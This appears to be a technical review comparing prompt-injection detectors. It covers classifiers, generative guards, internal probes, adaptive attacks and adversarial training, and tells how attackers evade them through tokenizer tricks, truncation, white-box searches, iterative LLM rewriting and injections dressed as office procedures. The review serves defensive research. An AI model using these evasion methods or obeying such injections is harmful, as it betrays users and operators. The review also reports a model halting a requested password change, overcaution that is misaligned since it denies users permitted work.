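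Detectors with classification heads vary just as widely. ProtectAI and deepset each fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base into a detector with a classification head. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector flagged 8% of the indirect injections and 4.2% of benign texts. Deepset's flagged over 99.9% of the injections but also 82.4% of the benign texts, which makes it useless as a filter. The two share a backbone and a type of output layer, so the difference comes from training and choice of threshold.

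### New prompts for generative guards

Guards that write their verdict also do worse on unfamiliar prompts. Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The new prompts put harmful requests in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a question from a supposed vendor. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

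The scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, against 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that let every prompt through would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, though it would be equally bad at recognising attacks on both. A rough correction using Young's overall figures still shows a drop for Qwen3Guard, from about 90% of the public attacks caught to between 29% and 36% of the new ones, depending on how it did on the ten harmless prompts.

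The correction almost completely removes the drop that Young reports for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, from 51.1% to 24.8%. The guard did about equally poorly on public and new attacks, catching about 22% of the public ones and somewhere between 19% and 27% of the new ones.

Young considers it possible but unproven that Qwen3Guard saw the public prompts, or similar ones, during training. The new prompts may also be harder, because Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed and some are ambiguous. In one, a self-described vendor employee asks how to get access to a vendor database, and many human moderators would want to know more before blocking the message. The result is good evidence that a score on public attacks does not predict a score on subtle ones, but weaker evidence that Qwen3Guard had memorised the public prompts.

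### Signals inside the target model

A probe on the target model can measure how the target reacts to a text, which a separate detector cannot do. Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of using this information on two models. They gave attacks and benign controls the same layout so that a detector could not tell them apart by format.

No method was best on both models. The exposure probe had the highest overall AUROC on Qwen, 0.836, and the lowest on Gemma, 0.683. PIShield had the highest on Gemma, 0.935, but scored 0.793 on Qwen. The exposure probe had scored between 0.959 and 0.976 in its developers' tests on another Qwen model. Gupta and Tembey changed both the model and the prompt format, so the lower scores in their tests can't be attributed to unfamiliar attacks alone. However, an operator who installs a published probe on a new model makes the same changes.

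Two of the five methods come from work not intended to build an injection detector, with very different results. One is the J-lens, developed at Anthropic, which translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use. Gupta and Tembey fitted a probe to its output using clean and injected texts. On Gemma, the probe separated failed attacks from benign texts with an AUROC of 0.788, but its AUROC for successful attacks was 0.519, barely better than chance, and most of its correct alarms would have been for attacks that did no harm.

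The other method, based on Role Confusion, uses probes that learn to identify which part of a prompt a token belongs to, such as the system message, the user's turn or a tool's result. It flags a text if the model represents outside material as though it came from the system message. On successful attacks it scored similarly on both models, 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma. Its probes learned from message roles, without examples of attacks, so they could not have picked up the typical wording of an attack collection. That alone doesn't explain the consistency, because the exposure probe, which did learn from injections, was just as consistent on these attacks.

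### Asking which label explains the text

*Safety Reconstructed* attributes some of these shortcuts to the training task. A guard trained to predict a one-word verdict can do well by relying on a few telling phrases and ignoring everything else. In one example, several guards reached high confidence as soon as they processed the words "credit card details", and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

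The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, turns the question around. It doesn't ask which label is more probable given the text. It asks under which label the text itself is more probable:

s(x) = log P(x | unsafe) − log P(x | safe)

The guard flags the text if s(x) is above zero. If a prompt's log-probability is −120 under "unsafe" and −122 under "safe", then s(x) is 2, which the sigmoid function turns into an unsafe score of 0.88, assuming the two labels are equally common beforehand. Statisticians call this kind of guard a generative classifier because it models how texts of each class arise. Guards such as Llama Guard are generative only in that they write their answers; in the statistical sense they are discriminative, like a classification head.

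LLaDA-Guard estimates the two probabilities with a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. The software puts the label "unsafe" in the input, hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens and records how much probability the model gives to the correct hidden tokens. It then does the same with the label "safe". Each verdict therefore takes at least two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, and more when the software averages over several random selections.

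One part of LLaDA-Guard's training loss rewards the model for making the text more probable under the correct label than under the wrong one. Another part rewards it for predicting the text well under the correct label, which forces it to account for every token. After training on 40,000 labeled examples, LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on seven benchmarks it had not trained on, ahead of guards built on stronger models. It also flagged fewer harmless prompts that look unsafe.

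LLaDA-Guard was also better calibrated, with a calibration error (the gap between a detector's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies) of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. This measure usually averages over safe and unsafe texts together, which can hide attacks that the detector confidently labels safe. Biswas tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on scams and misinformation in documents and found an error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

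These results are for harmful content, so they don't show how well the method would detect injections. The method also might not remove the shortcuts that Fomin found. If all the emails in the training data are safe, the layout of an email becomes more probable under the "safe" label, and every token of that layout counts towards a safe verdict. The score adds up evidence over the whole text, so a long harmless passage might outweigh one harmful sentence.

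### Unfamiliar characters and long inputs

The detector misses some attacks because of its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Look-alike letters from another alphabet, invisible characters and odd spacing can break a familiar word into pieces that rarely or never appeared in its training data. A person still sees the same word, and a large target model may also recognize it because it was trained on far more irregular text than a small encoder was. This weakness comes from the tokenizer, the training data and the size of the backbone, so replacing the output layer would not remove it.

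Applications can reduce the problem by converting unusual characters to standard ones before the detector scores the text. They should then send the converted text to the target model, so that it processes the same text the detector scored.

Long pages cause a simpler failure. If the software cuts a page off at an encoder's 512-token limit, the detector doesn't check the rest. This did not affect Biswas's results, because the longest document had 206 tokens, but an attacker who controls a 2,000-token page can put the instruction after the cutoff.

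Meta recommends splitting the page into segments, which avoids this. The page's score can then be the highest segment score, as in Fomin's tests of Prompt Guard 2. But each extra segment makes a false alarm more likely. If the detector flags 1% of benign segments, and the segments are independent, it flags about 4% of benign pages with four segments and 18% of those with twenty. The operator should therefore set the threshold using scores for whole pages. Splitting can also divide an instruction between two segments, which is a reason to let neighbouring segments overlap.

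Splitting also changes the text surrounding the instruction. For a detector like ProtectAI's, whose scores fell when coherent text surrounded an instruction, shorter segments might make attacks easier to detect. They could make attacks harder to detect when the only clue is that a line doesn't belong with the rest of the page. Decoders with long input windows avoid splitting, but they then have to detect a single hidden line among thousands of other tokens.

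## How does the detector hold up against an attacker who adapts?

Those tests used fixed collections of attacks. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the text until it gets past the particular detector in use. For the supplier's page x, the attacker has to meet two conditions at once:

s(x) < τ and f(t + x) = the attacker's chosen action

Here s is the detector's score, τ is its threshold, f is the target model and t is the rest of the target's prompt.

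For a two-class head, the first condition is a limit on the difference between two logits. Biswas set the threshold of the larger Prompt Guard 2 at 0.004, so a text passes if

z_attack − z_benign < ln(0.004 / 0.996) ≈ −5.5

A label-token score gives the same kind of inequality, using the logits for "yes" and "no". In both cases an enormous number of texts pass, because a detector with a 1% FPR has to pass 99% of benign texts. Replacing the output layer changes which texts pass, but many will always pass.

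The detector would be secure only if no text it lets through could make the target model do what an attacker wants. That is hard to achieve because legitimate documents contain instructions too. A calendar entry may ask its reader to email the organiser, and an attacker can ask for an email in much the same words. How quickly the attacker finds a text that both passes the detector and works on the model depends on what the attacker can see.

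### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with score access can submit texts and see the resulting probabilities. An attacker with verdict-only access sees only the final label or reply.

| Access | Classification head or label-token score | Verdict written as text |
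|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradient of the score | Gradient of the label's probability, less useful if the guard reasons first |
| Score | Can rank failed attempts | Available only if the application exposes token probabilities |
| Verdict only | Flagged or passed | Flagged or passed, possibly varying between runs |

A gradient estimates how the score would change if the attacker replaced each token. The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses these estimates to pick promising replacements, tests them and keeps the best. It works the same way on a classification head as on a label-token score, since both are smooth functions of a hidden state. A guard that reasons before giving a label is harder to attack because it may write a different rationale each time, so the attacker needs a text that works across many of them.

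White-box access is a realistic assumption for Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI's detector and Llama Guard, because anyone can download them. This matters most for indirect injection, where the author of a web page may never see how the office assistant responded to it. That author can test versions of the page on a private copy of the detector and publish only one that passes. An operator can prevent this by fine-tuning a detector and keeping it private, although an attack developed on a similar public model may still work.

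An attacker who can see the detector's scores can compare failed attempts. If one wording scores 0.30 and another 0.22, the second is a better starting point even though the detector flags both. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell the two apart, but can still work out what went wrong. *PIArena* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model rewrites the injection after each failure. The software asks for a stealthier version if the defence caught the injection, or a more forceful one if the injection got through but the target ignored it. This procedure needs no probabilities and can be used against any detector design. Withholding the probabilities also made little difference in the short search that Li and colleagues ran against Jev and GPT-6 Astra.

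Knowing a detector's prompt helps an attacker only if the detector has a template to imitate. Detectors like Prompt Guard 2 have no such template, which gives them an advantage against attackers who rely on imitation, but not against those who only reword the injection.

### A search against four detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors against an adaptive attacker in October 2025. ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard were fine-tuned encoders with classification heads. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, was a commercial service whose design is not public. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools while an attacker controls some of the text that the tools return. The attacker's search covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task.

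The search kept a pool of candidate injections. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of past attempts with their results and wrote eight new ones. The results included the detector's confidence score, whether it flagged the text, the target model's output and a rating from 1 to 10 by another language model. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so each success met both of the attacker's conditions.

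In the table, the "stock attack" is a fixed injection supplied with AgentDojo. "User tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished. The target is Gemini 2.5 Pro unless a column is marked otherwise.

| Detector | Stock attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
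| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the search's success rate against the first three detectors as above 90%, although their detailed results give 90% for two of them. These rates are close to the 100% that the search achieved with no detector.

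The Prompt Guard result is less dramatic than it looks, because the detector stopped very little even before anyone adapted to it. The stock attack succeeded 26% of the time with Prompt Guard and 30% without it. PIGuard shows the effect of adaptation more clearly. It stopped the stock attack completely, so a developer who tested only that attack would have reported a perfect result, but the search then succeeded in 71% of scenarios, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. PIGuard did make the attacker's job harder. The median successful search took 46 queries instead of 13, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded, but an automated attacker can easily send 46 queries.

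In the table, the search did better against GPT-5 Mini with ProtectAI's detector than without any detector, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. ProtectAI's detector sometimes misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it, which made the attacker's task impossible. Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks for this detector only.

According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors have higher false-positive rates than other defences, but the figures they give are for completed tasks. With ProtectAI's detector, the agent completed 39% of user tasks instead of 74%. A single false alarm can spoil a task with several steps, so the detector need not have flagged half of all benign texts to cause this drop. If it wrongly flagged each tool result with an independent probability of 12%, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 47% of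 tasks with five tool results. Nasr and colleagues also write that all four detectors substantially reduce the agent's usefulness. Prompt Guard looks like an exception, since its effect ranged from a loss of five points to a gain of five across four target models, as would be expected of a detector that rarely flags anything.

The search tried encodings, other languages and fake system logs, but many of the texts that beat the detectors presented the attacker's action as a routine office procedure, such as a check to complete before answering the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector couldn't flag such texts without also flagging many benign ones. The published examples don't tell the detector what to answer or imitate a template. The search defeated three encoders with classification heads by evasion alone, so any protection the heads gave against subversion didn't help.

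The experiment doesn't show whether a generative guard would have done better, because Nasr and colleagues did not test one in the same setting. Their attack on DataSentinel used a different method on different tasks. A generative guard might detect a fake procedure that a small encoder misses, or it might classify the procedure as genuine.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read in a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. They did not know whether a defence was in place and saw no detector scores, but they still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors, including 123 in what Nasr and colleagues call the strictest setting.

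At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. These scenarios also included defences other than detectors.

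The success rate per submission is a poor measure of how much a detector helps. In the Prompt Guard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the detector and 9.3% without it. In the challenge for ProtectAI's detector, the rates for the reasoning version of the same model were 32.5% and 12.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, the rates were higher because the competition rewarded shorter attacks, which gave contestants who found a working attack a reason to submit many variations of it. With GPT-5 as the target, the success rate in the ProtectAI challenge was 0.0% both with and without the detector, so the target model provided the protection in that case.

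### Rewriting an injection until it passes

Biswas tested a much weaker attacker on 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories. For each injection, a language model wrote four paraphrases that kept the instruction but made it sound like ordinary document text. The attacker then kept the paraphrase that the detector scored lowest. Biswas measured separately whether the selected paraphrases evaded the detector and whether they still worked when run through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

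| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewriting | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Missed after rewriting | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Worked on the target before rewriting | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Worked on the target after rewriting | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Missed and worked after rewriting | 15.4% | 16.5% |

After rewriting, Prompt Guard 2 missed 90 of the 91 attacks, but only 14 of those 90 had any effect on the target. Most of the rewritten attacks failed because the target did not act on them, not because the detector stopped them. Readers need both the FNR and the last row to see this.

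Rewriting the attacks may have left the attacker worse off. Biswas doesn't report how many of the 91 originals both evaded the detector and worked. In the larger set of about 210 attacks they came from, 23% did both against Prompt Guard 2 and 29% against ProtectAI's detector, with the same target. Both rates are higher than those after rewriting, although the margins of error overlap. The attacker's software chose the least suspicious paraphrase without checking whether it worked.

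A sensible attacker would rewrite only the injections that the detector catches, choosing paraphrases that both get past it and work. This strategy would succeed at least as often as the original injections. Biswas therefore treats the 15% to 17% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with more queries or a better rewriter.

The results behind the average also vary widely by kind of attack. All 13 instructions to answer in emoji worked on the target before rewriting. After rewriting, nine still worked and got past ProtectAI's detector, and four still worked and got past Prompt Guard 2. None of the rewritten misinformation, reversed-text or cipher attacks did both, but few of the originals had worked either. These figures are rough because each category has only 13 attacks.

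The rise in FNR also depends on Biswas's very low threshold. The original prompts had a mean score of 0.006 on Prompt Guard 2, so a threshold of 0.5 could have caught at most one of the 91, and an attacker would have gained almost nothing by rewriting them. Biswas did not run the rewriting attack on the Qwen judge, so this experiment, too, does not compare the two designs.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the effect on the target. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the detector passes it, on the grounds that any later harm depends on the target model and the application. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, since an operator may replace the target. But it would score the attack on Prompt Guard 2 at 98.9%, although 15.4% of the texts both got past the detector and worked on the target. A tester needs to report the evasion rate to describe the detector and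 the joint rate to describe the danger to a particular application. The joint rate before the attacker adapts is just as important, because without it nobody can tell whether adapting helped.

### A probe that withstood its developers' attack

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much better result for a linear classifier on a language model's internal states. They trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, using states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In ordinary tests, its false positive rate averaged 0.5% and its false negative rate 1.4%. They then attacked it with full access to the classifier, the model that supplies the internal states, and the target model. The detector missed 2% of the optimised attacks on one benchmark and none on three others, or about two of 400 attacks overall.

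The attack adjusted the injected instruction to reduce a combined loss:

loss = −ln(1 − p) + λ × (cross-entropy of the attacker's chosen response)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the text contains an injection. If p falls from 0.999 to 0.9, the first term falls from 6.9 to 2.3, so the search's objective improves before the classifier's verdict changes. The second term is small when the target model is likely to produce the response the attacker wants. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Zou and colleagues set it to 1.

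Zou and colleagues suggest that making the target obey and evading detection may be inherently conflicting goals, because changes that help with the first also make the injection easier to detect. DataSentinel's developers expected a similar conflict, but the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel. The evidence for PIShield comes from one gradient method with default settings, one value of λ and 100 rounds per attack. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG typically takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

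The goal was also harder than a real attacker's. The search had to make the target likely to produce the specific response it gives to the injected instruction alone. A real attacker who wants the assistant to send an email doesn't care how the assistant words its reply.

Zou and colleagues report only the FNR, so it isn't clear whether the optimised texts worked on the target. If they neither passed the detector nor worked on the target, the search may have failed to find good texts. One way to check would be to remove the second term and optimise only for getting past the detector. Such texts exist, because PIShield passes nearly all clean documents. If the search couldn't find them even with no other goal, its failure in the full test would be only weak evidence that PIShield is robust.

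Gupta and Tembey provide an outside test of PIShield, although their attackers did not try to evade it and were not given the detectors' scores. They replaced 53 of the 2,000 attacks for Qwen and 234 for Gemma because the originals had failed, adapting each replacement until the target obeyed. With both models, PIShield did worse on the attacks that succeeded than on those that failed, the opposite of what we would expect if obedience made an injection easier to detect.

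This is evidence against an inherent conflict, but it is inconclusive. Zou and colleagues gave their classifier only the outside text, whereas Gupta and Tembey's version also received the user's task, so the different input may explain some of the errors. A direct test would be to run a text-based search like the one by Nasr and colleagues against the original PIShield, using PIShield's score as feedback.

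Zou and colleagues tried PIShield's method on the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, and no layer gave good results. The classifier therefore seems to depend on the training that taught the model to recognise and follow instructions, even though that training can also make a prompted judge easy to sway.

Developers of newer detectors have tried other adaptive attacks. *BASIS* (2026), whose detector is also a probe, includes a test in which a genetic algorithm evolves natural-language injections to both influence the target and lower the probe's score. That should produce more realistic attacks than token-by-token optimisation. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that an optimised attack raised its detector's FNR slightly. Both teams attacked their own systems, and PIGuard's perfect result on the stock attack is a reason to wait for outside tests.

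### Training the head on attacks

The obvious repair is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, retrains the detector and repeats. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied this on decoders with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, each with a classification head in place of its output layer. The tasks included recognising spam and judging film reviews, but not detecting prompt injections.

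The main attack used GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each text. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about fifty times smaller. In all cases, the success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, so a low success rate may only mean that the tester stopped early.

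Adversarial training helped a great deal. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 new attacks against the current model and trained it on a mix of 1,000 attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. A model with a classification head can therefore learn to resist optimised attacks if the developer keeps generating new ones during training. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish between training on new attacks and training on a fixed set, citing earlier work on image classifiers in which the fixed set failed quickly.

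The learned resistance extended to some attacks outside the training data. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix with a beam search. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker inserted the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, but no model resisted well when the tokens were at the beginning.

Kanwat's retrained Shieldstral, which has no separate classification head, was similarly weak against imitated templates placed before the harmful request. The attacks and tasks differed, but in both cases the training data had few or no attacks at the start of the text. That gap is a simpler explanation for the weakness than the output layer.

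Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation each side needs. On the spam task, they measured how much the attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. When the defender doubled the training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate, which favours the attacker if model size is fixed. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Extrapolating from the models they tested, Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large ones could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. The comparison leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to optimise a new suffix for every text.

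These results may not fully carry over to a prompt-injection detector. While a spammer's suffix only has to change the classifier's answer, an injection must also influence the target model, which should make the attacker's task harder. But optimised token strings are very different from the fluent office procedures in the search by Nasr and colleagues, so a detector trained to resist the strings might still miss the procedures. The developer would therefore also need to generate fluent attacks during training and check that each one still worked on a target model.

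None of these adaptive tests compared detectors that differed only in the output layer. Howe and colleagues attacked some text-generating models, but those models had a different task and different training from their classifiers. A fair test would give the same attacker equal access to two detectors that differ only in the output layer, and the same number of queries against each. It would count an attack as successful only if the text both passed the detector and worked on the target.

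The tester could also try each successful text on the other detector. If most of the texts defeated both, the weakness would come mainly from what the detectors share. If the texts defeated only the detector they were developed against, the output layer would matter more, although some of the difference could be due to chance variation in training. To tell these two explanations apart, the tester could train two copies of each design and try the texts on the copy they weren't developed against.

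## Choosing, training and operating a detector

The company behind the office assistant has to make several decisions before it can screen suppliers' pages, including which output layer to use. A team that starts with the output layer may build a good detector for the wrong kind of text.

### What counts as an attack

Flagging every instruction in outside text fails for agents, because a tool's output can contain instructions the agent needs (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026, *RAISED*). For example, a website may ask for a confirmation code that it has just sent to the user's inbox, and the agent can't finish the task without fetching it. *RAISED* describes a model trained to resist injections that stopped at such a step during a password change the user had requested. A separate detector that flagged every instruction would cause the same failure.

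A better definition would cover instructions in outside text that divert the assistant from the user's request. A detector that receives only the page can't apply this definition, so the company must either give it the request as well or accept a narrower definition, such as text that tries to override earlier instructions.

The names of a detector's labels are a poor guide to what the labels cover. When Jacob and colleagues tested the first version of Prompt Guard, it labeled greetings such as "hello!" as injections. Prompt Guard's developers told the team that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the team's definition of an injection, so the team used that label instead.

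The definition of an attack also changes. Suppose the assistant starts to handle returns, and suppliers' pages routinely ask customers to email a photo of the damage. The team can add an exception the same afternoon if it uses a prompted judge or a generative guard that takes its policy from the template, but it would have to collect examples and retrain Prompt Guard 2. This is the best reason to keep a template, although it matters more for content moderation, where rules differ between products, than for prompt injection, where they change less often. The team would still have to retest after each edit, since changing only the prompt drastically changed the error rates of Fomin's judge.

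### Which backbone

In January 2025, Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned six backbone models on the same 20,000 examples and measured how many injections each caught at a low false-positive rate.

| Backbone | Parameters | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Attacks caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% |
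| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The largest model was clearly the best. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's lead over DeBERTa, an encoder, is more likely due to its size than to its use of label tokens (it answers with a single "1" or "0"). The smaller Llama answers in the same way, and at a 0.1% FPR it did no better than DeBERTa. The order of the middle four models changes from one column to the other, so small differences between them probably mean little.

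Chen and colleagues found nearly equal detection rates for a Qwen decoder and an encoder with a classification head. They also measured false alarms on unfamiliar documents by training each detector on one of two collections and testing it on clean documents from the other, then swapping the collections.

| Detector | Trained on SQuAD, clean TriviaQA flagged | Trained on TriviaQA, clean SQuAD flagged |
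|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with a head | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion, label token | 27.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion, label token | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The encoder did better than the small Qwen both times and better than the larger one once. The classification head may not be the reason, since the backbones also differ. Swapping the two collections changed the encoder's false-positive rate almost thirtyfold.

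These results date from early 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since then. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, published a more recent comparison in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. They tested detectors on 159 attacks generated by another model and 770 benign prompts from public-service chatbots. The false-positive rates below are calculated from these counts and the published precision and recall.

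| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 54.1% | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, prompted judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 |

The judges did much better, but the test favored them. Many of the attacks are harmful requests presented as fiction, research or code, which is closer to jailbreaking than to an instruction hidden in a web page. The judges' prompt also describes the kinds of attacks and innocent commands in the test. Le and colleagues ran the encoders and Qwen3Guard on a laptop chip but gpt-oss-safeguard through a remote service, so the times are only roughly comparable.

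The published figures for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. That is so much worse than chance that somebody may have swapped the labels. If so, it caught 63% of the attacks at a 0.4% FPR.

A low-compute detector may not need a transformer. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a linear classifier that takes about a third of a millisecond per text, compared with 49 milliseconds for the smaller Prompt Guard 2. In the paper's test, Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 of 248 attacks and flagged 14 of 276 benign texts. The linear classifier caught many more attacks but was less precise. However, its developers had designed its training data, and the test came from the same project.

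*GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble of small recurrent networks that takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the language models tested on the same hardware. Two of those models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had higher F1 scores. The paper claims "architectural immunity" for GuardNet because it has no language-modeling head and can't interpret its input as a command to generate text. GuardNet may be immune, but a better reason to think so is that nobody trained its networks to follow instructions.

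### A head or a label token

The output layer hardly affects the amount of computation, because a head and a label-token score both need one pass through the backbone, which accounts for nearly all of it. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of fifteen guards, the median time with one request at a time was 63 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 86 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The judges in the Singapore study took seconds, largely because they wrote a structured analysis before the verdict. Adding reasoning beyond this analysis lowered the F1 of every judge tested.

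A developer might also want a head because a prompted language model can flag many benign inputs, as Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a few examples, asked it whether a text contained an injection, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In most experiments the model was ShieldGemma, a guard trained to detect harmful content. It caught 96% to 98% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also flagged 31.1% of benign examples. When the target was Gemini 1.5 Flash, it flagged 82.1% of benign examples.

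Shi and colleagues planned to fine-tune "simple classification heads on top of pre-trained models", with the stated aim of robust classification at a low false-positive rate. They list the classifier's own vulnerability to injected instructions as a separate limitation and point to a different remedy for it, a classifier that never sees the outside text. Their account therefore doesn't support the idea that Google chose heads because heads resist injected instructions.

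The readout may not have caused the false alarms. The benign examples were spam emails, and Shi and colleagues suspect that ShieldGemma flagged them because it was trained on harmful content. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to reflect on the text and answer yes or no, it caught at least 98.7% of the attacks and flagged only 2% of the benign examples. Fine-tuning ShieldGemma on prompt injections might have fixed the problem without adding a classification head.

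A classification head still has practical advantages. The team can retrain it without touching the rest of the model, and several heads can share one backbone. A head also needs no rule for handling unexpected replies, which developers can get wrong. Jacob and colleagues treated any reply other than "1" or "0" as benign, so an attacker who confused their Llama model into replying with something else would have got an adversarial prompt past it.

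A team with one fixed definition of an adversarial prompt can sensibly default to a fine-tuned model that receives only the page, with whichever output layer tests better. If the definition must change often or depends on what the user asked for, the detector needs a template, and the team should expect to train it against text that imitates the template.

### Training data with hard benign examples

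A detector learns the boundary between attacks and benign texts only where its training data has examples on both sides. If every benign example is a question about the weather, the detector can separate the classes by the word "ignore" alone. The company therefore needs benign texts that look like attacks, such as an invoice that says to disregard the previous version, or an article that quotes an injection. Le and colleagues included such texts in their test set and called them "false positive traps". The texts came from real chatbot traffic, where blunt commands about formatting a table or restoring a draft are common.

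The right mixture of training data depends on the traffic the detector will screen. Jacob and colleagues trained one detector with chat messages among its benign examples and another without, then set both thresholds to flag 0.05% of benign application data. On chat messages, the first detector flagged 0.06% and the second 0.32%. But the first also caught fewer attacks on application data at that threshold, 53.7% compared with 70.9%, a drop that Jacob and colleagues call modest. A company that screens only web pages would do better to leave the chat messages out.

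Chen and colleagues also found that detectors trained on injections only at the start of a document, or only at the end, did much worse when the injection was elsewhere. Training on a single position worked best when the injections were in the middle, but the team should still include all three positions. Reducing the share of attacks in the training data is a poor way to prevent false alarms, because it lowered detection faster than it lowered false alarms. For the smallest Qwen model, going from 20% attacks to 10% produced more false alarms.

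Training a detector takes a manageable amount of data. Jacob and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 62.0% of attacks at a 1% FPR when trained on 1,000 examples, 89.6% with 5,000, and 94.8% with 20,000. At a 0.05% FPR, using more than 5,000 examples did not improve detection.

To compare designs, the team should train them all on the same examples. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does this with small classifiers and larger models, and reports ready-made guards in an appendix because their developers used different training data. But most published comparisons put ready-made guards in the main table.

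### The threshold and the base rate

Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector has 70% recall at a 1% FPR. Out of a million messages, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector flags 700 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign messages. Only 700 of its 10,690 flags, about 6.5%, are real attacks. In general,

share of flags that are attacks = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of messages that are attacks, R is the recall and F is the FPR.

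Better recall hardly changes this. If the detector caught every attack at the same FPR, still only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% with the original recall would raise that share to 41%. Real detectors lose some recall when the threshold rises, but raising it can still be worthwhile. For Jacob and colleagues' best model, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms from about 9% to 40%, while recall would fall from 94.8% to 65.3%.

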